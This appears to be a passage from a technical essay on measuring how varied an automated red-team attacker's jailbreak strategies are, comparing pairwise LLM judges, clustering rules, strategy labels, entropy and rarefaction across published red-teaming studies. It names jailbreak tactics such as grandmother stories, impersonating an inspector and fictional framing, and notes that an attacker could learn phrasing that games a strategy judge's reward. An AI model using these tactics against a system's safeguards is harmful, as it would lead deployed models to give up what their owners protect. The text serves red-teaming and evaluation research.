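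Another rule compares each attack with one *representative* of each existing group. The program starts a group with the first attack. It compares each later attack with the representatives in turn, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. With ten groups, 200 attacks need fewer than 2,000 comparisons. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups a model's answers to factual questions by meaning in this way, and justifies the rule by transitivity. If sameness is transitive, an answer that matches one member of a group matches them all, so the other members don't need to be checked.

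Verdicts on attacks may well not be transitive, in which case the number of groups depends on the order in which the attacks arrive. Suppose each new attack is compared only with the first member of each group, its representative. If the attacks from the earlier example arrive in the order A, D, C, then D joins A, but C doesn't match A and starts a second group. If D arrives first, both of the others match it and there is only one group. The number of groups also depends on how the representative is chosen. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a later paper on the method of Kuhn and colleagues, always uses the first member. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied a model's answers are, picks a member at random. With random picks, the order A, D, C is equally likely to give one group or two.

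*Correlation clustering* uses all the verdicts at once. It looks for the grouping that contradicts as few of them as possible, where the number of contradictions is

$$\#(\text{"same" pairs placed apart}) + \#(\text{"different" pairs placed together}).$$

Nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance, because the grouping that contradicts the fewest verdicts determines it. For A, D and C, putting all three together contradicts one verdict, and so does putting either A or C in a group of its own. Three separate groups contradict two verdicts, so the method rules out three groups but leaves one and two tied. Such ties matter less in a large collection, because each attack has many verdicts. However, the method needs all 19,900 comparisons, and finding the best grouping is impractical for large collections, so programs look for a good one instead.

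### How small errors change the count

Two worked examples show how differently the judge's mistakes affect these rules. Both assume the judge's errors are independent, so a mistake about one pair doesn't make a mistake about another more likely.

In the first example, the 200 attacks contain two strategies, 100 grandmother stories and 100 claims of authority. The judge always recognizes a matching pair and makes a false merge in only 0.1% of the others. There are $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ pairs with one attack from each strategy, so the judge wrongly links about ten of them. A single wrong link is enough to join the two components. The chance of having none is

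$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005,$$

so connected components almost surely reports one strategy, even though the judge was right about 99.9% of the pairs that differed. For an even chance of reporting two, it could make no more than about one false merge in 14,000 such pairs.

In the second example, all 200 attacks are grandmother stories, and the judge makes a false split in 10% of pairs. The program compares each attack with one representative per group. When there are $k$ groups, a new attack starts another group only if the judge wrongly answers "different" $k$ times in a row, which happens with probability $0.1^k$. On average, it takes 10 attacks to go from one group to two, another 100 to reach three, and another 1,000 to reach four. After 200 attacks, the program therefore reports three strategies in roughly three-quarters of runs, although there is only one. If two attacks counted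 as the same only when the judge answered "same" in both orders, and false splits rose to 19%, the program would usually report four.

Each rule copes well with the other example:

| Rule | Two strategies, 0.1% false merges | One strategy, 10% false splits |
|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with representatives | 2 | about 3 |
| Correlation clustering | 2 | 1 |

Correlation clustering gets both examples right because it weighs each mistake against many correct verdicts. In the first example, the true grouping contradicts about 10 verdicts, while merging everything would contradict about 9,990. In the second, each story has 199 verdicts, of which about 20 are wrong. Moving a story into its own group would remove about 20 contradictions and create about 179.

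The group sizes can also reveal a problem that the number of groups hides. In the second example, the three groups would typically hold about 180, 18 and 2 attacks. An owner who saw those sizes and read the two attacks in the smallest group would soon find another pair of grandmother attacks.

If a judge's errors were independent, it could be right about only 80% of pairs and correlation clustering would still separate the stories from the claims of authority, because each story would have about 79 "same" verdicts with other stories and only 20 with claims of authority. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that treats role play and hypotheticals as one technique will answer "same" for nearly every such pair, and no rule for forming groups can recover a distinction that is missing from the verdicts. Hybrids such as D cause a milder version of this problem, since they get "same"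 verdicts with attacks from two groups. The count therefore depends mostly on how the errors are distributed, which a judge's overall accuracy does not show.

### Relatives outside red teaming

The best-documented judges of sameness work on ordinary answers, stories and maths solutions, so their results bear on attacks only by analogy. The simplest of these tasks is the one that Kuhn and colleagues set themselves. They wanted to measure how unsure a model is of an answer, which requires knowing when two answers mean the same. They sample several answers to one question and group them by meaning. Then they calculate the *semantic entropy*,

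$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Counted as three answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Counted as two meanings, they have an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is.

Under this approach, two answers have the same meaning if each *entails* the other, so that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. A small language model trained to recognize entailment checks both directions, with the question attached to each answer so that "Paris" can entail a full sentence. Both checks are needed because entailment can hold in only one direction. A strategy judge that sees the same two attacks in reverse order, by contrast, is answering the same question again. Kuhn and colleagues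 labelled 300 answers by hand and found the entailment verdicts 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

The test can separate answers that differ only in detail. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a question about when a television service launched. One answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the date, so the method split the answers and counted the model's answer as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes a similar false split between two correct accounts of heating ice that ordered their information differently. It recommends going back to average cosine similarity, and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also groups answers by their embeddings.

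Some evidence supports that move. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) takes groups based on a language model's entailment verdicts, a small entailment model's verdicts and embeddings, and compares them with groups made by a person. None of the three methods was best on every measure, and embeddings did about as well as the others. But this result probably doesn't carry over to attacks, because embeddings pick up the differences in content that usually separate right from wrong answers to a factual question, and attacks with the same intent share most of their content.

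Entailment itself is no help with attacks either, since one grandmother story does not logically imply another. Zhang and colleagues work with a looser relation that comes closer to what a strategy judge needs. Two outputs are *functionally equivalent* unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with the same plot and new names is equivalent to the original. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by this definition, trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the remaining 100. It agreed with the human label on 79%, with an F1 score of 0.811. (An appendix gives 71% with the same F1 score, but on 100 pairs only 79% is consistent with it.)

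They then had 20 language models answer each prompt ten times and counted the groups of equivalent answers. The average number of groups ranged from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for the much smaller Llama 3.2-1B. If the classifier had wrongly split 20% of equivalent pairs, independently, ten equivalent answers would have averaged about 2.0 groups. Claude's average of 1.76 therefore suggests a false-split rate no higher than about 13% on its answers, though many of them were probably near-duplicates and so easier to judge than the test pairs.

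Li and colleagues found that a small classifier outperformed two large general-purpose models on the human labels from NoveltyBench. Their classifier, trained on those labels and built to read longer texts, correctly judged 78% of the 100 test pairs, and both GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may have closed the gap. Still, the classifier had learned from 1,000 examples how these particular annotators judged pairs, while the larger models had only a written definition.

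For maths, where the question was about strategies, Li and colleagues had no human labels. They asked Llama-3.3-70B whether pairs of solutions used different strategies and trained a second classifier on its answers. That classifier matched Llama's answers on 89% of 200 held-out pairs, but it is unknown how often Llama's answers would match a mathematician's.

Both classifiers were meant to reward variety during training. Ordinary GRPO training for quality cut the number of distinct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave on NoveltyBench from 5.28 to 2.08. When Li and colleagues multiplied each output's quality reward by the share of other outputs it differed from, the model gave 5.49 distinct answers, and its quality scores also rose. Part of the gain in variety may not be real, because the classifier that supplied the reward learned from the same annotations as the one that supplied the score, so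 a model that fooled the first could easily fool the second. An attacker rewarded by a strategy judge would have the same opportunity.

Hu and colleagues avoid pairs altogether. They sample eight solutions to a problem and show them all to the judge in a single query, and the judge sorts them into groups with each solution in exactly one. Comparing eight solutions pair by pair in both orders would take 56 calls. Since the answer is already a set of groups, intransitive verdicts cannot arise. The training signal for solution $i$ is its usual GRPO advantage $A_i$ multiplied by a weight that shrinks as its group grows:

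$$w_i A_i = \frac{A_i}{f_i^{\alpha}},$$

where $f_i$ is the size of the group and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect.

In the lemonade chatbot example, one verdict can greatly change an attack's advantage. Suppose seven of eight attacks are grandmother stories, the eighth is the inspector attack, and only the inspector attack and one story succeed. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73. With $\alpha = 1$, the successful story's advantage falls to 0.25, while the inspector attack's stays at 1.73. If the judge mistakes the inspector attack for another grandmother story, both get 0.22, and the new strategy earns no extra reward. The weight also applies to failures, so an unusual attack that fails takes a larger penalty than a failed grandmother story.

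The method improved results in maths. Hu and colleagues also checked by hand which known human methods appeared among 32 solutions to each of 20 competition problems. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other sixteen. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about the judge. It shows that training on the judge's groups widened the range of methods, but not that a person would have formed the same groups. Hu and colleagues warn that the judge may group solutions wrongly when their lines of reasoning overlap.

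The procedure is also limited as a way to count strategies, because the judge states new criteria for each problem before it sorts the solutions. This does little harm in training, where each solution is compared only with the other seven. But 200 attacks might have to be judged in batches, and the judge could sort one batch by the kind of story and the next by the kind of excuse. Someone matching up the groups from different batches would then have to decide again which attacks use the same strategy.

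### Pairwise verdicts in red teaming

Red-team researchers have been slow to take up any of these designs. In *AutoRISE*, diversity makes up 10% of the score that guides the search for attacks, and it is still measured by embedding similarity. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports attackers that looked varied by cosine distance but struggled to produce attacks in different categories, and proposes a distance based on the categories instead. *TreeTeaming* (2026), on attacks against models that accept images, uses strategy diversity as one of its main measures and acknowledges that the measure has limitations. Song and colleagues count labels. It is hard to find a red-team paper whose main diversity figure comes from a language model's pairwise verdicts, and there may be none. The number of calls required could be part of the reason, since labelling 200 attacks one at a time takes 200 calls and comparing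 every pair in both orders takes 39,800.

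## Labelling each attack's strategy and counting the labels

Labelling takes fewer calls than pairwise judgment because the judge labels each attack once instead of comparing it with every other attack in its group. During training, the attacker built by Song and colleagues wrote 28 conversations for each of 416 intents in each of three passes, so labelling every conversation once takes about 35,000 calls. Comparing every pair within each group of 28 would take about 472,000 calls, even if the judge saw each pair in only one order. The strategy judging and the other diversity calculations cost them about $24 per training run.

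However, the count depends entirely on the wording of the labels. If the judge labels one grandmother story "fictional framing" and another "storytelling", the two attacks count as two strategies.

### Where the labels come from

A fixed list prevents that problem. The judge's prompt contains the attack and a list of strategies with definitions, and the judge may use only the names on the list. Song and colleagues use this design in training, with their list of seven strategies. Their judge reads a whole conversation in one call and decides separately, for each turn and each strategy, whether the turn uses that strategy. The prompt tells the judge to label a turn by what it does, not by the goal of the whole attack, and to leave it blank if it only makes conversation. The judge must also quote words from the turn to support each label. In the main training run, at most 1.17% of conversations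 received no label.

The opposite design lets the judge describe strategies in its own words and merges the descriptions afterwards. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* is an early large example. Its researchers wanted to find the techniques ordinary chatbot users had invented, and a fixed list would have missed new ones. They selected the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public collections of chat logs. To remove requests that used no technique, they sent each user's message to a model with light safety training and kept only the messages that got a harmful answer, which left about 16,850.

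The researchers read roughly 200 of these and defined 35 "tactics". GPT-4 then restated the underlying request of every message in the collection in plain words and listed the message's tactics, including any missing from the 35. It also copied the passage where each tactic appeared, explained its choice and defined every new tactic. It found 6.26 tactics per message on average, or 105,438 in all.

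Many of these tactics were the same technique under different names, so the researchers merged them by definition. They used an embedding model to turn the definitions into vectors, then clustered the vectors with a similarity threshold of 0.75, which reduced the 105,438 tactics to 5,688 groups.

Embeddings are probably better suited to grouping definitions than to comparing attacks. A definition such as "asks for the information as part of a story" doesn't mention lemonade, so the intent can't dominate the vector. The total still depends on the threshold and on how consistently GPT-4 phrased its definitions. The two collections of chat logs produced 2,526 and 3,903 groups separately, a sum of 6,429, but only 5,688 when combined, so about 740 groups seem to have occurred in both. Users may really invent thousands of rare techniques, but GPT-4 would also produce thousands of rare groups if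 it described common techniques slightly differently each time.

A third design suits a list that is too long to put in every prompt. For evaluation, Song and colleagues use the 397 entries of the Déjà Vu dictionary. The embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B finds the 20 entries closest to each turn, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, picks all that apply. The program then combines the labels from all the turns, counting each strategy once per conversation.

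The judge can't choose the correct entry if it isn't among the 20 on the shortlist. The similarity experiment by the same researchers showed that embeddings reflect an attack's intent more than its strategy, so the shortlist may favour entries that resemble the attack's topic. For example, a story in which the grandmother explains where the owner buys his lemons could bring up entries about finding suppliers and push "fictional context masking" out of the top 20.

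### Plain count and effective number

The *plain count* is the number of different labels that occur at least once. It treats a strategy behind half the attacks and a strategy that appears once as equals. To take frequency into account, let $p_k$ be the share of all labels that name strategy $k$. The *entropy* of the labels has the same form as the semantic entropy of a model's answers, but in bits:

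$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

leaving out strategies that never occur. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the label of an attack picked at random. The *effective number of strategies* is $2^H$.

If four strategies are equally common, $H$ is 2 bits and the effective number is 4, the same as the plain count. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the labels and the others for 1% each, $H$ falls to 0.24 bits and the effective number to 1.18. The plain count is still 4, although someone who reads a handful of the attacks will probably see only one strategy.

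Both figures depend on how an attack that combines techniques is labelled and counted. Of the five lemonade attacks, A and B are stories, C is the inspector, D is the story about an inspector, and E is the gradual escalation. The figures vary with whether D gets one label or two. If it gets two, they also vary with whether each use of a label counts separately or the combination counts as its own strategy.

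| Treatment of attack D | How often each label occurs | Plain count | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, fiction | 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.59 |
| One label, authority | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.87 |
| Both labels, each use counted | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.75 |
| The combination as its own strategy | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.79 |

The differences are small with five attacks but can be very large with long attacks. WildTeaming messages contain 6.26 tactics on average, and a message with that many could have a combination that no other message shares. Counting combinations would then give nearly as many strategies as messages.

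### What a few wrong labels do

Suppose all 200 attacks on the lemonade chatbot are grandmother stories, and the judge labels them from a list of 35 strategies. It gets 95% right, and its errors fall evenly on the other 34 labels. The chance that a particular wrong label never appears is $(1 - 0.05/34)^{200}$, or about 0.745, so the expected plain count is

$$1 + 34\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.05}{34}\right)^{200}\right] \approx 9.7.$$

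An owner who looked only at the plain count would believe that the attacker had nine or ten strategies. The effective number is much less sensitive to the errors. With a share of 0.95 for the true label and 0.05/34 for each of the others, $H$ is 0.54 bits and $2^H$ is about 1.45. (In a typical batch of 200 it would be slightly lower, around 1.36, because most of the wrong labels won't have turned up yet.)

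Collecting more attacks makes the plain count worse. With 2,000 grandmother stories and the same judge, the expected count is about 33, nearly every label on the list, while the effective number stays near 1.45.

A judge that can give an attack several labels has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each of the 35 strategies, always recognizes the story, and wrongly marks each of the others as present only 0.5% of the time. After 200 attacks that all use the story, the expected plain count is between 22 and 23 and the effective number is about 2.5, even though there is only one strategy and more than 99% of the judge's decisions are right.

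The effective number does little to correct systematic errors. If the judge labels half the grandmother stories as fiction and the other half as role play, the plain count and the effective number are both 2. The effective number is also barely affected by real but rare strategies. An attacker that writes 190 grandmother stories and ten attacks with ten new strategies has an effective number of only 1.37, even though those ten attacks may be the most useful ones it wrote. Their labels look just like random errors on the grandmother stories. The owner can easily tell the difference by reading the ten attacks, so it is sensible to publish both the plain count and the effective number and check the rare labels by hand.

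Wrong labels also matter when they feed back into training. Song and colleagues reward a conversation for using strategies that are rare in its group. If $p_{i,k}$ is the share of strategy $k$ among the labels of conversation $i$, and $\bar p_k$ is the average of these shares over the group's sufficiently successful conversations, the reward is

$$R_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k}\log \bar p_k \;-\; \alpha\, H(p_i).$$

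The first term is large when the conversation uses strategies that are rare in the group. The second term subtracts $\alpha = 0.3$ times the entropy of the conversation's own labels, so that an attack gains less from mixing many techniques.

Without the second term, in a successful group of seven grandmother stories and one inspector, each story would receive 0.19 bits and the inspector 3 bits. The average over the group is 0.54 bits, exactly the entropy of the group's labels, so an attacker that raises its average reward also raises the effective number of strategies. But if all eight attacks are stories and the judge mislabels one as obfuscation, that story receives the 3 bits. Random mistakes of this kind add noise and probably do little lasting harm, but if certain phrasing reliably triggers the wrong label, the attacker can learn to use it.

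### Comparing attackers of different sizes

A plain count also grows with the number of attacks, even when the judge makes no mistakes. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* also applied its pipeline to 400 attacks by the system PAIR and found 162 groups of tactics, compared with 5,688 in the chat logs. The chat logs have 35 times as many groups, but they also have 42 times as many messages as there are PAIR attacks, and GPT-4 found more tactics per message (6.26) than per PAIR attack (4.64). These totals therefore don't show how many more techniques users have than PAIR.

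Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes, and Song and colleagues borrow their solution, *rarefaction*. It asks how many different labels an attacker would show if one looked at only $m$ of its $N$ attacks. If $N_k$ attacks have label $k$, the expected number is

$$E[S_m] = \sum_k\left[1 - \binom{N-N_k}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}\right].$$

Suppose an attacker has 100 successful attacks, 90 labelled "story" and 10 labelled "inspector". Its plain count is 2 labels. A random ten of those attacks has a 67% chance of including at least one inspector attack, so the expected count for ten attacks is 1.67. This expected count can be fairly compared with the plain count of an attacker that succeeded only ten times. Song and colleagues estimate it by putting each attacker's successes in 80 random orders, keeping a running count of distinct labels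 in each order, and averaging the counts.

CoFiBreak's developers compared it with several other attackers, including SEMA, whose developers trained it for success alone. The attacks' intents came from HarmBench. Among equal numbers of successful attacks, CoFiBreak's had 1.9 times as many different labels as SEMA's against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Equal numbers matter because CoFiBreak succeeded on 10.7% of first attempts against GPT-5-mini and SEMA on 5.7%, so CoFiBreak's total number of different labels would have been higher even with the same mix of strategies.

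Rarefaction doesn't correct wrong labels, and these are plain counts from a judge that can give each turn many labels. The errors could push the ratio either way. If the judge credits both attackers with the same number of false strategies, the ratio understates CoFiBreak's lead. But SEMA's attacks on one intent are often near-duplicates, which tend to get the same wrong label repeatedly. CoFiBreak was rewarded for varied content as well as varied strategies, so its attacks could get a greater variety of wrong labels, which could inflate the ratio. A ratio of almost 2 against two different victims is unlikely to come entirely from labelling errors, but its exact size means little until someone has checked a sample of the labels.

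Unlike distances, the labels also have names, which a developer could act on. Among successful attacks, "fictional context masking" was the most common label against GPT-5-mini, while "stepwise instruction elicitation" was the most common against Claude and Gemini. Some names are less helpful. Attacks labelled "explicit illicit objective" succeeded unusually often against Gemini, but that label sounds like the absence of a technique.

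For each victim, the ten most common entries made up between 47% and 55% of all label uses. Since no other entry can be more common than the tenth, the effective number must have been more than 16, however unevenly the labels fell among the top ten. This figure isn't comparable to an effective number from a list of seven or 35 entries, because a dictionary of 397 divides the same attacks much more finely.

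### One list, two attackers

Label counts are safer to compare when they use the same list of tactics. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify the attacks of two attackers by WildTeaming's 35 tactics. One attacker came from their system, Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model to play both attacker and victim, so that the attacker has to find a new attack whenever the victim learns to resist an old one. The other was trained against a victim that never changed.

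The attacker with the fixed victim used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic appeared in more than 30% of attacks. The effective number of strategies was 1.9 with the fixed victim and 4.6 with self-play.

The effective number of 1.9 fits the entropy definition. With one tactic at 86.3% of attacks, that definition gives 1.9 if the remaining 13.7% are spread over the equivalent of about six equally common tactics. Another popular formula, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, could not give more than 1.35.

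The same arithmetic shows that the 1.9 is weak evidence of the weaker attacker's true repertoire. That attacker may have had one dominant tactic and several minor ones, or a single tactic that GPT-4o misread in one attack out of seven. Labelling error is a less plausible explanation for the gap between the two attackers, because GPT-4o would have had to mislabel more than 70% of the self-play attacks to produce the second distribution from a single strategy.

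Measured with embeddings, self-play also made the attacks more diverse, but only by 17.8%, whereas the effective number more than doubled. Some of the variety may be in the attacks' intent rather than their strategy. The attacker trained against the fixed victim drifted towards disinformation campaigns whatever request it started from, and by the end of training only around 60% of its attacks were faithful to the original request. A change of topic affects an embedding but should not affect a strategy label.

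### Labels that come from the attacker

Some attackers describe their strategy before they write the attack, so no judge has to describe it. *TreeTeaming*, which attacks models that accept images, works this way. One language model proposes strategies and arranges them in a tree, with broad categories as branches and specific strategies as leaves. Another model turns each leaf into pictures and text. When the first model adds a strategy, it is given the whole tree and has to make the new leaf different from the existing ones.

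*TreeTeaming* measures how far apart the strategies are instead of counting these leaves. A count would be pointless because the system stops at 15. The name and prompt of each strategy are passed through CLIP, an embedding model for images and text, and two scores are calculated from the resulting vectors. kNN-distance is higher when the vectors are further from their neighbours, and kNN-entropy is higher when they are spread more evenly.

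The researchers call a direct comparison of these scores with earlier work infeasible, because each earlier method has a single fixed strategy and so has no strategy diversity to measure. Instead, they pooled 15 published methods and compared TreeTeaming's strategies with the pool. Against GPT-4o, 15 TreeTeaming strategies had a kNN-distance of 0.275, and the pool had 0.263. With five strategies from each, the pool scored higher, at 0.215 to 0.205. The entropy scores for 15 strategies were 2.705 for TreeTeaming and 2.694 for the pool. The differences are slight, but the result is respectable for a system that starts from one example, since the pool represents the work of 15 research teams.

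The kNN-entropy is not the entropy of a set of labels, so raising 2 to its power doesn't give a number of strategies. It also depends strongly on how many strategies are scored. The pool's score was 1.604 for five strategies, 2.282 for ten and 2.694 for fifteen, so two scores are comparable only when they cover the same number of strategies. In one useful comparison within the system, the researchers replaced the tree with a plain list of earlier strategies, and the score for attacks on GPT-4o fell from 2.705 to 2.538 while the success rate fell from 87.6% to 71.8%. They attribute the loss to strategies that were only slight variations on earlier ones.

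An attacker's description of its strategy is also a statement of what it meant to do. The finished attack may do something else, such as leaving the inspector out of a planned story about an inspector. To catch such cases, *TreeTeaming* has a small model check whether each attack carries out its strategy. One person then checked 200 of these verdicts:

| | Person: follows the strategy | Person: does not |
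|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 170 | 15 |
| Checker rejects | 3 | 12 |

The checker accepted 98.3% of the attacks that followed their strategy, and 91.9% of the attacks it accepted had followed theirs. These rates look high mainly because most of the attacks did so. Of the 27 that didn't, the checker rejected only 12. About 8% of the accepted attacks therefore had the wrong description. In the example above, a lower error rate of 5% was enough to make one strategy count as nearly ten.

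### When labels and embedding distance disagree

Labels and embeddings can rank the same attackers in opposite orders. In its tests on the model Vicuna-7B, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* gives both the average similarity of each method's successful attacks, over all intents, and the number of groups of tactics that the pipeline found:

| Attacker | Mean similarity | Groups of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 36 |
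| PAIR | 0.530 | 27 |
| WildTeaming | 0.527 | 55 |

AutoDAN's attacks are almost identical when compared by embedding, but AutoDAN has more tactics than PAIR. The same was true for the other three open models, where AutoDAN had 36 to 40 groups and PAIR had 28 to 30.

Much of this is due to the long hand-written prompts that AutoDAN evolves. Its attacks share much of their text and differ mainly in the request. A long prompt can combine many techniques, and if the judge finds ten tactics in the shared text, the count includes all ten, even if every attack contains the same ten. The remaining groups could come from small changes during the evolution, or from GPT-4 describing the same passage differently in different attacks. The plain count can't separate these sources because it only records that a tactic occurred in at least one attack.

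The count of 36 may be fair for a developer who wants to know which techniques are in the collection, but it is badly misleading as a count of the different ways AutoDAN attacks. The similarity of 0.969 reflects that variety more accurately. Treating each combination of tactics as one strategy would bring the two measures closer together, provided the judge labelled the shared text the same way every time.

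For PAIR and WildTeaming, the two measures disagree in the other direction. Their average similarities are practically equal, but WildTeaming has twice as many groups of tactics. The labels are probably the better guide in this case. The similarities are averaged over pairs of attacks with different intents, and neither method pads its attacks with a long shared text, so both averages mostly reflect the variety of the requests in HarmBench. However, WildTeaming has an advantage in the count because it builds its attacks from tactics that the same kind of labelling found in the chat logs, so the judge is looking for the tactics used to build the attacks.

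At the last checkpoint, the first and third of Tava's three training runs were almost equally varied by embedding distance. They had kept 64% and 62% of their original distance, and the mean distance was 0.143 in both. But in the first run, 79% of the successful attacks belonged to one family of strategies, hypothetical framing, which covers stories as well as thought experiments. In the third run, 32% belonged to that family, 30% to contextual manipulation, 19% to format transformation and 17% to instruction override. The effective number of families was therefore about 2 in the first run and about 4 in the third.

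Tava wrote seven short strategy descriptions, and a program compared embeddings, without a language-model judge, to give each successful attack the label of the nearest description, or "Other" if none was close enough. An attack that combined techniques still got a single label. The labels come from the same embedding model as the distances and share the weaknesses of embeddings, including sensitivity to intent. Each run trained on its own selection of 96 intents, so the difference between 79% and 32% may partly reflect how the program assigned labels. Tava collected no human labels to check the program's labels.

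Even if the labels are roughly right, the two measures need not contradict each other, because they cover different attacks. The distances compare attacks on the same intent, using 26 intents held out from training. The family shares pool successful attacks across all 96 training intents. Suppose an attacker always uses a grandmother story to get the lemonade recipe and always poses as an inspector to get the code to the back door. Across both intents, it has two equally common strategies and an effective number of 2. Within each intent, the effective number is 1, and the embedding distance is as small as for an attacker that writes only grandmother stories.

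The third run could have worked like that, with a favourite family for each intent. It could also have used several families for every intent but worded them so similarly that the distances stayed small. Calculating the effective number for each intent and then averaging would distinguish the two cases. The difference matters to the café owner because the first attacker would never find out whether an inspector can get the recipe.

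## Whether a judge gives the same answer twice

A strategy judge is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict every time it gets the same question, and *correct* if the verdict is right. A judge that answered "different" for every pair of attacks would be consistent, but it would be wrong about any pair that shares a strategy. Consistency is easier to measure because it requires only repeated calls to the judge, not human labels.

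A judge's inconsistency sets a minimum on its error rate. If a judge labels a pair "same" in one run and "different" in the next, and the pair has a right answer, one of those labels is wrong. A judge that changes its label on 20% of pairs between two runs must therefore be wrong at least 10% of the time, averaged over both runs. A judge that never changes its labels could still have any error rate.

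Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured consistency and agreement with human scores in two small judges run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with the same rubric. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. However, the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen but further from the human scores, which it exceeded by 23 points on average, compared with 10 for Qwen. Disagreement among the people is unlikely to explain the judges' weak agreement with them, since the average correlation between any two people was 0.967.

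These judges rated quality, and larger judges may do better. Tiwari also does not report the judges' *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A low temperature alone would make identical scores common.

### Ways of asking again

There are several ways to test a strategy judge's consistency:

| Test | What changes | What a changed or impossible verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
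| Repeat the call | Nothing | Chance in the judge's output |
| Swap the attacks | Which attack comes first | An effect of order |
| Reword the question | The phrasing, with the meaning kept | Dependence on phrasing |
| Reorder the taxonomy | The order of the listed strategies | A preference for certain places in the list |
| Judge alone or in a batch | The other attacks in the prompt | Influence from neighbouring attacks |
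| Check triples | Nothing, but three verdicts go side by side | Verdicts that cannot all be true |

Repeating the call comes first, because chance affects all the other tests too. A verdict that changes after a swap might have changed anyway.

Researchers report a judge's consistency across repeated calls in several ways, and the percentages are easy to confuse. Suppose a judge gives its usual answer about a pair in 90% of calls. Its *flip rate*, the share of calls that depart from the usual answer, is 10%. Two of its calls agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time, and three all agree $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 73\%$ of the time.

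In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better. Each model judged each of 29 pairs 50 times at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely between pairs. The median pair had a flip rate of 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while eight pairs exceeded 20% with each judge. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. The order of the answers was randomized each time, so the flip rates reflect order effects as well as chance.

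*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a similar result in different units. Its steadiest judge on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers, gave the same verdict in all three runs for just 61.3% of cases. If every case were equally noisy, that would mean a flip rate of about 15%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much steadier in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), where it gave identical scores in three runs at temperature 0 for 94% of the answers it rated for misalignment.

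This kind of noise should also affect strategy judgments, because it comes from how language models produce text and doesn't depend on the question. It will probably be greatest for hard pairs. A judge is likely to call two grandmother stories the same every time, but to vary between "same" and "different" when it compares one of them with the story about an inspector.

When a judge labels attacks by strategy, one attack can get several labels, so the full set is harder to reproduce than any single label. If the judge decides separately on each of seven strategies and repeats each decision 98% of the time, it reproduces the full set for only $0.98^7 \approx 87\%$ of attacks. With 35 strategies, the figure is 49%. These lower figures are the relevant ones if each combination of labels counts as a strategy.

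### Order, wording and company

In the largest test of order effects, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026, *Reliability without Validity*) ran 16 judges several times on the same pairs of answers, in both orders and at temperature 0. Swapping the answers changed 9% of verdicts for the median judge on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively right. Llama 3.3 70B went from 8% to 25%, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder set.

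Repeated calls can miss an order effect because a judge may give the same biased answer each time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score for consistency across runs, 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the worst position bias in the study. Its rate of choosing the answer in first position was 19 percentage points away from an even 50%.

The swap rates of 9% and 17% probably don't apply to strategy judges. A judge that always prefers the first answer changes its verdict when the answers are swapped. But "same" and "different" don't refer to a position, so a judge that always answers "different" would pass the swap test. Order could still affect these judgments in a subtler way. The first attack might influence how the judge interprets the second, much as the students in Medin and colleagues' study described an ambiguous drawing to match the one next to it.

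Sensitivity to wording is more likely to carry over. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten of the questions, 20 times each. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. Some of those majorities must have been narrow, so chance could account for part of the change. Still, asking whether two attacks use the same strategy leaves more to the judge's interpretation than the fairly familiar question of which answer is better, and a small change of phrasing could easily change whether the judge counts one strategy or two. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking for this sensitivity before comparing a judge with people, since otherwise the comparison partly reflects the prompt's wording.

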